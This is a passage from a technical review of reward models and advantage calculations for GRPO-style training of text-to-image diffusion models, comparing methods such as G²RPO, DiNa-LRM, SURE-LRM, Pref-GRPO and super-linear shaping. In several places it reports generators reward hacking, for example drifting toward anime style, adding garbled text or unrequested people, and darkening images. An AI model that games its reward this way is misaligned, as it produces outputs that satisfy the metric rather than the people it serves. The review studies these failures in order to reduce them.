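Adding three advantages makes the learning signal up to three times as large, which by itself could speed up training. The AdamW optimizer probably cancels most of this effect, because it rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients. Zhou and colleagues also cap the gradient norm at 1.0, and the clipping range for probability ratios doesn't depend on the size of the advantages. Their method also has no KL term that a larger reward signal could outweigh, as Flow-GRPO does.

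The code limits advantages to a maximum size of 5, which might matter more. In a group of 12, a single normalized advantage can't exceed $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, so the limit would never affect training with one reward and one granularity. The sum of three advantages can reach almost 10. Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether the limit applies after the addition. If it does, it caps the advantages of images that score far above or below their group at all three granularities. That would be about one image in ten if scores were normally distributed and the three granularities fully agreed. Some of the benefit could then come from limiting outliers. Dividing the sum by three in an otherwise identical run would test both this possibility and the effect of a larger signal.

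The more serious gap is the missing comparison at equal computation. The same increase in sampling would allow groups of about 21 images instead of 12. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under a mild condition, the variance of a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Going from 12 to 21 would reduce it by about 43%. Larger groups average out both independent score errors and the randomness in which directions the sampler tries, while extra finishes average out only the score errors. If most of the error is shared by all three finishes, larger groups may be a better use of computation.

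Another option is to replace the three finishes, which take 27 steps in total after the first random step, with a single, finer finish of 27 steps. This would use the same number of network passes, need a third of the scoring, and produce images closer to the 50-step images used in evaluation. The studies that reward individual steps disagree about how much finer finishes help.

Training with only the coarse finishes would also be a useful test. If taking every third step worked as well by itself as all three granularities together, the benefit would come from something about coarse pictures and have little to do with combining advantages.

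### Follow-up work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of G²RPO. Savani and colleagues compare their method with it only in words, noting that G²RPO leaves the second half of the denoising steps untrained and still bases each advantage on the final image's score. The closest follow-up, *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026), is by the same researchers as G²RPO. It combines the usual advantage within a group with one that compares each score with a running average of past scores. *AdaGRPO* adds this to Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and Flow-CPS, but not to G²RPO, so it provides no new test of multiple granularities.

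## Making the reward model less sensitive to incidental detail

G²RPO leaves the reward model unchanged and averages out some of its errors. Another approach is to make the reward model less sensitive to incidental details. How much this could help depends on how sensitive current reward models are, which few researchers have measured directly.

### Nearly identical images, different scores

In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) generated images for 1,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3. They scored each image before and after adding 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255, a change nobody can see. They tested three measures of how well an image fits its prompt: CLIPScore, VQAScore (how strongly a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked about the match) and DSGScore (which splits the prompt into separate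 questions).

| Measure | Average, Stable Diffusion 3 | Average, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Average change per image | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 26.39 | 25.76 | 0.74 | 7.30 |
| VQAScore | 91.18 | 76.26 | 0.44 | 10.36 |
| DSGScore | 93.66 | 83.23 | 3.09 | 50.00 |

The invisible change typically shifted an image's CLIPScore by more than 0.63 points, the gap between the average scores of a 2024 generator and a 2022 one. DSGScore can change by 50 points if a prompt yields only two questions and one answer changes.

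A change of 0.74 points is 0.0074 on the scale of 0 to about 0.4 used for CLIP Score in earlier sections. The two example groups of CLIP scores from Sun and colleagues had within-group spreads of 0.011 and 0.001, so an error of this size could change the ranking within the narrow group. But Zhang and Wan report only the size of each change, not its direction. Adding 1 to every pixel makes all the images slightly brighter. If this moved all the scores the same way, much of the shift would cancel within a GRPO group.

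Compression and resizing can also change automatic measures of image quality. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021), both compression and the choice of resizing function changed FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones (lower is better). For a generator trained on JPEG images, lightly compressing its output improved FID from 4.00 to 3.48, probably because the compression added artifacts that the real images also had. FID rates whole sets of images, so these results don't show how compression affects the ranking of images in a group.

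No one appears to have published similar tests for HPS-v2.1, PickScore or ImageReward. *Bias at the End of the Score*, an audit of demographic bias in reward models, notes that their robustness as scoring functions "remains largely unknown".

### Training on slightly altered images

Making small random changes to training images can make a reward model less sensitive to such changes. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They trained their reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from two unnamed generators. The model adds a scoring layer to Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model. Before each training image reaches the model, the code changes its brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% each, shifts its hue slightly, and adds random noise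 to the pixels with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the full pixel range.

These changes are small. The brightness change leaves a mid-gray pixel with a value of 128 between about 122 and 134, and the noise typically moves a pixel by about 1.3. The vote stays the same, so the model learns that such differences shouldn't affect which image wins.

A short calculation shows what this does to the training loss. Let $m$ be the preferred image's score minus the other's, and let $\delta$ be the change in $m$ that the alterations cause. If $\delta$ is small and averages zero, the expected loss is

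$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(m+\delta)\big] \approx -\log\sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\text{Var}(\delta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The last term penalizes the model when the alterations change the difference between two scores. It is largest when the scores are close, which is where GRPO is most vulnerable to errors. A shift that both images share doesn't affect $m$, so the penalty targets the part of the error that can distort advantages.

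The method can't remove a preference that voters have. If people tend to vote for brighter pictures, the model can still learn to reward brightness, because an image that is 20% brighter than its rival stays brighter after both change by up to 5%. The alterations also don't include blurring or sharpening, so they don't teach the model to ignore the texture lost in coarse denoising steps. Random pixel noise is closer to leftover sampler noise, but sampler noise is in the latent and looks different after decoding.

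Ban and colleagues do not compare reward models trained with and without these alterations, so the benefit is unknown. Their reward-model ablation varies only the number of votes. They trained FLUX.2-dev with reward models taken from four stages of their own training and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the results with the original generator. The trained generator won 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had been trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% at 100,000, 61.1% at 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. Each batch contained about 1,000 votes, so the 10,000-vote model had received only about ten updates. Part of the improvement may come from longer training rather than more varied data.

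The alterations don't prevent reward hacking. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on the Arena score alone, its win rate against the original model peaked at 50.7%, and it became steadily worse at following prompts. Better results required extra rewards based on checklists for each prompt. Even then, the trained generator added garbled text or turned requested illustrations into photographs, which are far larger changes than a 5% shift in color.

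It also isn't clear that the Arena model is a better training reward than PickScore. With the same checklist rewards, the generator trained with the Arena model had a higher win rate than the one trained with PickScore when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge (64.2% against 58.1%), but a lower one when GPT-5.4 was the judge (56.1% against 61.1%).

### What a less sensitive scorer could miss

Users sometimes ask for a particular brightness, contrast or amount of grain. Scores from a reward model completely insensitive to these properties couldn't show whether a picture fits a prompt for a dim, grainy photograph. The Arena alterations are probably too small to change whether a picture fits its prompt, but stronger ones might.

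Existing reward models already handle requests for styles that deliberately break the usual rules of beauty badly. *Position* (2025) tests HPSv3 on photographs in such styles, taken from professional photography platforms. It pairs each photograph with a clean generated image that lacks the requested style. HPSv3 scored both images against the prompt that asked for the style, and gave the photographs significantly lower scores. More training on altered images could make this worse by weakening the model's ability to match such requests to the contents of an image.

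Robustness can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports this loss for CLIP models trained to resist small changes designed to fool them. Such changes are much harder to resist than random ones, so training a model to resist mild color changes should reduce accuracy less.

Some small details should count for more. To restore realism, Hong and colleagues added a reward from ArtifactReward, a small scorer they trained on a small curated dataset to penalize visible artifacts. A slightly blurred hand could be a detail that depends on the sampler or a fault that a user will see, and the aim is to make scores insensitive to the first but sensitive to the second.

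### A reward model that reads noisy latents

Reward models can also use noise on purpose. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built DiNa-LRM, a "diffusion-native latent reward model", from the first 12 layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a small scoring network. It scores the latent directly, without decoding it into a picture. Because Stable Diffusion was trained on noisy latents, DiNa-LRM adds noise even to a finished image before scoring it.

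Liu and colleagues trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons. For each pair, they drew a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, mixed the same random noise into both latents, and trained the model to predict the original vote. Noise hides details that may have decided the vote, so the model should be less certain when there is more of it. They express this as

$$P(\text{preferred image wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r^+ - r^-}{\sqrt{2\,\sigma_u^2(t)}}\right), \qquad \sigma_u^2(t) = 2t^2 + 0.01,$$

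where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two scores. At $t=0$, a score difference of 0.5 means near certainty that the higher-scoring image wins. At $t=0.4$ the same difference means a probability of 73%, and at $t=0.8$ it means 62%. Mistakes on very noisy images therefore pull less strongly on the model.

DiNa-LRM normally scores an image once, at $t=0.4$. It can also read the image at $t=0.2$, 0.5 and 0.7. The backbone then processes three noisy versions, and the scoring network reads all their features together and returns one score. Liu and colleagues call this noise ensembling, although it merges features and doesn't average three separate scores. They tested it on four sets of human comparisons:

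| Model | ImageReward test | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiNa-LRM, one noise level | 60.34% | 82.13% | 75.04% | 68.43% | 71.49% |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | 61.75% | 84.31% | 74.86% | 68.98% | 72.48% |
| HPSv3 | 67.03% | 85.36% | 76.03% | 70.95% | 74.84% |

The gain is about one percentage point, with none on HPDv3, the dataset DiNa-LRM was trained on. It also depends on letting the uncertainty vary with the noise level. When Liu and colleagues fixed the uncertainty at one value for all noise levels, reading three levels lowered the average from 70.68% to 70.41%. They suggest that the changing uncertainty may lead the model to learn different features at different noise levels.

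Using three noise levels takes three passes through the backbone. With a single level, DiNa-LRM needed 71% less computation than HPSv3 to calculate a reward, and the complete training step used 51% less memory. If three passes need three times the computation, the reward calculation would still take about 13% less than HPSv3's. But reading 20 layers of the generator at one noise level raised accuracy to 72.76%, slightly higher than reading 12 layers at three noise levels, so the deeper version is probably the better use of computation.

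The training results also suggest how noise affects a scorer's robustness, which the Arena study leaves open. With fixed uncertainty, a DiNa-LRM trained only on clean latents averaged 64.93%, while one trained across all noise levels averaged 70.68%. The two were almost equal on HPDv3, so most of the benefit appeared on unfamiliar datasets. However, this noise is much stronger than Arena's, and the backbone had already been trained on noisy latents, so the result may not apply to a vision-language model.

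### How much the added noise changes the score

Adding noise makes the score itself random. Liu and colleagues measured this by scoring 1,000 pairs from HPDv3 ten times each with new noise. This is the most direct measurement available of how incidental randomness affects an image preference model:

| Noise level | Standard deviation of one image's score | Average score difference in a pair | Readings that disagreed with the majority |
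|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 0.27 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.56 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.155 | 0.93 | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.344 | 1.25 | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.474 | 1.41 | 6.3% |

The order of a pair rarely changed, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the scores are reliable. That holds for these pairs, whose scores at the default level differ by about six standard deviations on average (taking the standard deviation as the square root of the reported average variance). Images in a GRPO group are often much more alike. If two images' average scores differed by only 0.155, independent noise would reverse their order 24% of the time. Using the same noise for every image in the group, as in DiNa-LRM's training, might cancel some of this error.

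The added noise could make the model less sensitive to leftover grain. In the earlier ten-step example, Flow-GRPO's sampler left noise of 0.079 in the finished latent. Mixing that latent with fresh noise at $t=0.4$ gives a total noise level of

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + (0.6\times0.079)^2} \approx 0.403,$$

which is less than 1% above the level the model expects. The same noise also hides real fine texture, so the model may miss differences in detail that people care about. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a latent reward model may overlook some pixel-level artifacts. They do not test it on grainy and clean versions of the same image.

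DiNa-LRM can still be hacked. In a long run with a fast version of Flow-GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium began to add people the prompt hadn't mentioned and drift toward an anime style. PickScore, which wasn't used in training, rose at first and later stalled or fell. Using several noise levels improves the prediction of votes, but the reported training runs with a specified noise level used only $t=0.4$, so there is no evidence yet that using several trains better generators.

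### Noise levels and step counts average different errors

Reading an image at several noise levels may sound like G²RPO's use of several step counts, but it addresses a different error. DiNa-LRM reads one finished image several times, while G²RPO scores several different images. To see why this matters, write one reading as

$$R = \text{quality} + f + u,$$

where $f$ is the error from how the sampler finished the image and $u$ is the error from the noise that the reward model added before reading it. Averaging three independent readings of one image cuts the variance of $u$ to a third but leaves $f$ unchanged. If a long denoising step has blurred a face, the face is blurred in all three readings, although strong noise may hide the blur. Averaging over three step counts reduces whatever part of $f$ differs between the finishes.

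HPS-v2.1 and PickScore don't add noise before scoring, so they have no $u$ to average out. Part of the benefit of taking several readings with DiNa-LRM may be that they reduce randomness the model itself introduces. The readings take less computation than G²RPO's extra finishes because they need no extra denoising. The two methods could be combined by scoring each of G²RPO's finished images with DiNa-LRM at several noise levels, but no published experiment appears to do this.

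Neither kind of averaging removes a bias that one reward model has at every noise level and step count. Averaging scores from different reward models can weaken such a bias if the other models don't share it. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of image inpainting (filling in missing parts of a picture), models trained on data chosen by a combination of reward models ranked first or second in three of four evaluations by GPT-4. But the study suggests that HPSv2 and many other reward models share biases, which would remain when their scores are combined.

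### Giving uncertain scores less weight

DiNa-LRM assumes the same uncertainty for every image at a given noise level. Yet at the same level, one latent may already show a clear subject while another could still become several things. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, therefore built SURE-LRM, which predicts a score and an extra variance for each latent. With noise level $\sigma$, the total variance is

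$$V = 2\sigma^2 + \sigma_0^2 + v,$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is a small constant and $v$ is the model's own estimate for that image and prompt.

The model learns $v$ from ordinary votes, with no labels for how certain each vote is. The predicted probability of the correct vote is $\Phi(m/\sqrt{V^+ + V^-})$, where $m$ is the preferred image's score minus the other's. Lowering the variances raises this probability if the model ranks the pair correctly. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the probability is below 50%, and raising the variances reduces the loss by bringing it closer to 50%. Because this could lead the model to predict large variances everywhere, Li and colleagues penalize them. Without that penalty, average accuracy on the four test sets fell from 73.54% to 68.72%.

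The full model's 73.54% is about two points above DiNa-LRM's single reading with the same backbone. SURE-LRM ranked 79.4% of 2,000 pairs correctly. It was right on 90.1% of the half with the lowest predicted variance and 68.7% of the other half, so the variance clearly helps identify which rankings are reliable. But the model had seen these pairs in training, and the gap between the halves may be smaller on new images.

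To train a generator, Li and colleagues convert each variance into a reliability, $\rho = 1/\sqrt{V}$, and compare it with the average $\bar\rho$ of the samples at the same denoising step. The sample's reward then gets the weight

$$\beta = \beta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\min\!\big(\max(\rho/\bar\rho - 1,\ 0),\ B\big).$$

Samples with below-average reliability get only the base weight, while more reliable ones get extra weight up to a limit. On the 2,000 pairs, the average $v$ was 0.172 for correct rankings and 0.214 for wrong ones. At $\sigma=0.4$, two samples with these values would have reliabilities only 2% above and below their mean. The weighting therefore has little effect unless $\lambda$ is large, $\beta_{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, or individual variances differ much more than these averages.

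Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with this method scored 0.338 on HPS-v2.1 and 1.370 on ImageReward, compared with 0.315 and 1.200 when trained with DiNa-LRM. An independent HPSv3 score also kept rising for longer before it diverged from the training reward. However, the two methods differ in both the reward model and how the generator uses it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The method also passes the reward's gradient directly into the generator, one denoising step at a time, whereas GRPO compares images in groups. Whether such weights would help GRPO is untested.

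Predicted uncertainty can't reveal a bias in scores that the model predicts with high confidence. If voters consistently choose saturated pictures, SURE-LRM can learn to give those pictures high scores with low variance, and the weighting would then reinforce the bias.

### Scoring unfinished images without finishing them

A reward model that reads noisy latents could also score partly denoised images directly. Methods with stepwise rewards usually finish denoising these images with an ODE sampler before scoring them. Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, built DeFlowCritic for this purpose, again on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it on about 5,000 images from GPT Image 1.5, each paired with one correct prompt and several prompts containing deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong color or count.

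They compared it with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that looked at the noisy latents after decoding. A scorer passed the test on an image only if it scored the correct prompt above every wrong one. With about six wrong prompts per image, guessing would succeed about 14% of the time:

| Scorer | Noise 0.465 | Noise 0.602 | Noise 0.707 | Noise 0.780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, no extra training | 58.41% | 22.66% | 12.73% | 5.23% |
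| Qwen3-VL, trained on noisy images | 92.16% | 85.07% | 77.64% | 67.22% |
| DeFlowCritic | 97.08% | 96.67% | 95.83% | 91.03% |

Before training on noisy images, Qwen3-VL did worse than guessing at the highest noise level, perhaps because it gave several prompts the same score, which counts as a failure. The training recovered most of the loss, so unfamiliarity with noise was the main problem. The generator's own features still did clearly better, especially at high noise. But the test gave Qwen3-VL raw noisy pictures, while reward models in methods such as DenseGRPO score finished ones, so we can't tell from this test which approach gives better stepwise rewards.

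DeFlowCritic is built to score noisy latents, which reduces the need to finish the image before scoring, but Khan and colleagues still found it useful to remove some noise first. When they used its scores to train a generator with GRPO, scoring very noisy latents directly gave 20.41 on GenEval2. Taking short ODE steps to a noise level of 0.602 before scoring raised this to 21.44, and continuing to 0.278 raised it to 22.06. The last version took 1.72 times as long as direct scoring.

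### Pairs that share an image

DeFlowCritic is trained on examples that keep the image fixed and vary the prompt, so differences in brightness or grain can't explain why one prompt fits better. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, use the same idea to improve ordinary reward models. The two images in a normal preference pair often differ in style and artifacts as well as content, so a model can predict many votes without relying much on the content.

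HPSv3 scored 66.9% on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match captions to images when the same things appear in different arrangements. The vision-language model that Su and colleagues name as its starting point scored 83.4%. The DiNa-LRM and SURE-LRM studies both list an older version as HPSv3's base, so part of the gap may come from the version difference. Su and colleagues mixed ordinary preference pairs with pairs that share an image, which they call CrossPairs. Using the resulting reward model for reinforcement learning improved generators' GenEval results by an average of 5.5%.

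This makes the reward model better at judging content, but it doesn't teach the model to ignore incidental detail. Split the score into a part that depends only on the image and a part that depends on how the image fits the prompt:

$$r(x,c) = a(x) + b(x,c).$$

When two training examples share an image, $a(x)$ cancels, so training on them neither encourages nor discourages a preference for saturated or grainy pictures. The images in a GRPO group differ, so $a(x)$ does affect their advantages.

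Khan and colleagues had DeFlowCritic score 200 images from each of three sources. All the images matched their prompts according to a vision-language model. Images from GPT Image 1.5 averaged 0.97 and those from the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium averaged 0.82, although no training example had labeled one image as worse than another. The critic had learned to give higher scores to images that looked like its training images. This was useful here, since training on the critic's scores also raised HPSv3, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

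An older approach changes the score after the reward model has produced it. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization* (2024) introduces TextNorm, which adjusts an image's score for its prompt by comparing it with the same image's scores for contrasting prompts. If the adjustment depends only on the differences between these scores, $a(x)$ cancels, along with any effect of grain or brightness that is the same for every prompt. But $a(x)$ also contains much of what makes a picture attractive regardless of the prompt, so removing it completely would leave little reward for making better-looking images.

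## Changing how scores are turned into advantages

Researchers have also tried to limit the damage from score error without changing the images. Most of these methods keep the reward model and change only how its scores are turned into advantages. Pref-GRPO also replaces the reward model with a judge that compares two images at a time.

### Win rates instead of scores

Wang and colleagues designed Pref-GRPO to remedy what they call the illusory advantage, in which GRPO inflates tiny score differences. A judge model, UnifiedReward-Think, picks the better image in every pair within a group, which takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight. Each image's reward is its win rate $w_i$, the share of the group's other images that it beats. The training code then subtracts the mean win rate and divides by the spread, as it would with scores.

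Wang and colleagues argue that it is easier to tell which of two similar images is better than to score each one accurately. They also argue that the size of the difference between scores is often uninformative, and that a ranking leaves it out.

Win rates help when one score is far off. In the earlier four-image example, a large error in image D's score wrongly turned image C's advantage positive, to +0.34. The win rates from the same scores are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which make C's advantage negative again, at −0.45. In a group of eight, one extreme score can produce an advantage of up to 2.65, but the top win rate in a fully ranked group always gives 1.53.

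Win rates don't help when an error changes the order. After the coarse finish in the same example, C had the highest score, so it would also have the highest win rate.

Near-tied groups also keep their full weight. If a judge only guesses, the win rates of eight images have a typical spread of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 when the judge ranks them consistently. The narrower spread suggests that the comparisons are unreliable, but dividing by each group's own spread gives both groups full-sized advantages.

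### How much comes from the judge

To separate the arithmetic from the judge, Wang and colleagues trained another model on win rates computed from ordinary UnifiedReward scores. All these runs started from FLUX.1-dev:

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
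| Win rates from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

On UniGenBench, Pref-GRPO beats training on scores by 5.84 points. Changing how scores are turned into advantages accounts for 0.70 of those points (12%), and changing the judge accounts for the other 5.14. The first change's share is 26% on GenEval and about a fifth on PickScore and ImageReward, so most of the measured improvement comes from the judge. Some of that may come from seeing two images side by side, and some from UnifiedReward-Think being a better model than UnifiedReward. The paper doesn't include a run in which UnifiedReward-Think scores images one at a time, which would separate the two effects.

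The 0.70-point difference is also hard to distinguish from chance. Two tables in the same paper give different UniGenBench scores for the untrained FLUX.1-dev, 61.30 and 60.97, a gap of 0.33. Every metric in the table moved in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring.

The arithmetic may matter more for how the pictures look, since training on win rates weakened the drift toward darkness. Slower learning can't easily explain this, because the model trained on win rates ended with a higher UnifiedReward score (3.20) than the one trained on the scores directly (3.14). Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the "key stabilizing factor". The pictures support that conclusion better than the benchmark scores do, but nobody measured how dark the pictures became.

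Training with the pairwise judge outperformed training on UnifiedReward scores most on rendered text (47.13 versus 34.44) and logical reasoning (44.09 versus 32.05). It also raised the style score from the untrained model's 83.90 to 88.40, whereas training on HPSv2 lowered it. The judge rewards different things than UnifiedReward does, so rescaling UnifiedReward's scores could not have produced these results.

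Adding CLIP Score to the pairwise reward raised UniGenBench from 69.46 to 70.02 and GenEval from 70.53 to 71.26. But PickScore fell from 23.02 to 22.86 and ImageReward from 1.44 to 1.41. Wang and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking in this run.

Comparing every pair of images takes longer than scoring each image separately. The scoring time per training step rose from 3 to 7 seconds for groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of 16. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, so Flow-GRPO's groups of 24 would need about 50 seconds at the same rate.

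### What the noise test covers

Wang and colleagues describe Pref-GRPO as robust to noise because its UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92 in the earlier test with 10% of comparisons flipped. The effect of such flips is easy to calculate. A win survives with probability 0.9, and a loss becomes a win with probability 0.1, so the expected win rate is

$$0.9\,w + 0.1\,(1-w) = 0.8\,w + 0.1.$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes the 0.1, and dividing by the spread removes the factor of 0.8, so on average training pushes the model in the same direction as before.

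The remaining error is random scatter. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33. The flips shrink this to 0.26 and add scatter with a standard deviation of 0.11. The correlation between noisy and clean win rates is then about 0.92, so error makes up roughly 16% of the update's squared length under the same idealization as before. The test was fairly mild, because at a flip rate of 22%, the error rate inferred earlier from ImageReward's annotators, the correlation would be 0.76 and the error's share 42%.

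However, random flips are harsher than a real judge's mistakes in one way, because they reverse clear comparisons as often as close ones. A real judge probably makes most of its mistakes on images of nearly equal quality.

A biased judge would have a different effect. Suppose that in 10% of comparisons, the judge ignores quality and picks the darker image. Let $d_i$ be the share of the other images that are lighter than image $i$. The expected win rate is now

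$$0.9\,w_i + 0.1\,d_i.$$

Normalization can't remove $d_i$ because $d_i$ differs from image to image, so every group pushes the model slightly toward darker pictures, which random flips don't do.

### Giving large differences more weight

Sun and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to win rates. Their super-linear advantage shaping, introduced in May 2026, makes large score differences count for even more. With $\Delta r_i$ for an image's score minus its group's mean, the shaped advantage is

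$$\tilde A_i = \text{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

The code then divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch instead of each group's own.

The reasoning starts from how much a training step may change the probability of each possible image. Let $\pi_i$ be the current probability of image $i$, $\delta_i$ the change in it, and $A_i$ the advantage. The best small step maximizes the gain in reward minus a cost for moving away from the current model:

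$$\sum_i A_i\,\delta_i - \frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\pi_i}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta_i = \eta\,\pi_i A_i$, so the change is proportional to the advantage. Sun and colleagues divide each image's penalty by $|A_i|^\gamma$, which penalizes changes in probability less for images with large advantages. The solution becomes $\delta_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,|A_i|^\gamma A_i$, which has the same form as their formula.

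The rule follows mathematically from the new cost function, but whether that function is the right one depends on the paper's premise that small advantages are mostly noise and large ones are safer to follow.

The premise is most plausible when comparing groups. In the example with two groups of CLIP scores, the wide group has ten times the spread of the narrow one. If score errors are about equally large in both, the wide group deserves more trust:

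| Rule | Weight of wide group relative to narrow group | Weight of outer images relative to inner ones |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by group spread | 1 | 3 |
| Divide by batch spread | 10 | 3 |
| Super-linear, $\gamma=0.5$ | 32 | 5.2 |
| Super-linear, $\gamma=1$ | 100 | 9 |

Within a group, the premise depends on what causes extreme scores. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the best estimate of an image's true difference from the mean is a fixed fraction of the measured difference, and a linear rule is right. A super-linear rule makes sense if a few images really are much better or worse than the rest. But if extreme scores usually come from scoring mistakes, the rule gives the mistakes more influence. The earlier example with a large error in D's score shows the difference. These advantages all have the same overall size:

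| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores, standard advantage | +1.39 | +0.28 | −0.28 | −1.39 |
| Error in D, standard advantage | +0.85 | +0.51 | +0.34 | −1.70 |
| Error in D, win rates | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Error in D, super-linear with $\gamma=1$ | +0.48 | +0.17 | +0.08 | −1.93 |

Sun and colleagues also derive an upper limit on $\gamma$ that is meant to keep training steps small. For bounded scores, the last step of the derivation divides an inequality by the logarithm of the largest possible score difference. That logarithm is negative when the difference is less than 1, as it is for HPS-v2.1 and CLIP Score in practice. Dividing by it then reverses the inequality, so the derivation gives a lower limit instead.

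They trained two generators on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP Score together, using DanceGRPO as the baseline. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small older model, went from 0.42 to 0.53 on GenEval with the new method and to 0.51 with DanceGRPO. The difference was larger for FLUX.1-dev:

| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.66 | 61.08 | 69.22 |
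| DanceGRPO | 0.54 | 60.64 | 65.72 |
| Super-linear shaping | 0.67 | 62.60 | 68.32 |

DanceGRPO did considerable damage here, and the new method prevented most of it. But the new method's overall gains over the untrained model are small, and long prompts got slightly worse. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained mostly short prompts. On short prompts, action rose from 61.69 to 70.15 and logical reasoning from 27.52 to 41.06, while rendered text fell from 37.64 to 28.16, the same drop as with DanceGRPO. Style fell from 86.20 to 82.30, compared with 76.30 for DanceGRPO, so the method reduced the bias against some styles but didn't remove it.

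It is unclear how much of this comes from the power function, because the method also replaces the group's spread with the batch's, and the paper reports no run with only that change. The paper also doesn't state which value of $\gamma$ the experiments used.

### Removing or pooling the standard deviation

A simpler remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by a standard deviation, or to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Both give groups with nearly tied scores less influence. If Flow-GRPO's code already divides by the batch's standard deviation, as Lee and colleagues say, some published results include this remedy.

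The main evidence from image generators is in *GARDO* (2025), a study of reward hacking in diffusion models. Removing the standard deviation from the advantage calculation reduced reward hacking and improved scores on metrics outside the training reward. The model learned almost as quickly and still reached a high training reward, but the change alone did not solve the problem. One would expect this partial improvement if near-tied groups get too much weight and the reward model is also biased.

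Most other tests used language models. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, score written answers between 0 and 1 using checklists, an overall judgment and automatic checks. They compute the advantage as

$$A_i = 6\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

When each reward's difference from its group's average is multiplied by 6, the best answer gets an advantage of +3 in a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, but only +0.3 in a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing by a spread of 1/6 in every group. For image scores with a typical spread of 0.01, the corresponding factor would be 100.

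Weng and colleagues compared the two rules by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open language model. The runs looked alike at first, but the one without the standard deviation later improved faster and peaked higher on both the training reward and a test of instruction following. They present this comparison as a diagnostic, not a main result, and it used a different reward model from their main experiments.

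In the same paper, Weng and colleagues measured how often rescoring an answer changes the sign of its advantage, which the image studies did not. They scored the same 16 answers to each of 100 prompts ten times. The rate of sign changes between scorings was 18.6% when language models did all the scoring and 11.8% when automatic checks of explicit requirements contributed to the score. Changing the divisor can't prevent these reversals, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

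*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that normalization helps when the random error in rewards is small and does harm when noisy scores lie close together. This is because the measured spread includes the error as well as differences in true value. In its experiments, removing the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of answers under a learned preference reward, but made little difference for mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards. HPS-v2.1 and PickScore are more like the preference reward, so training with them should also benefit from this change.

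There is also a clear case of harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the correct format. These are averages over five runs:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

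Without standard-deviation normalization, the model learned to make correct calls but never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward varied more and outweighed the format reward. GDPO avoids this by normalizing each reward separately.

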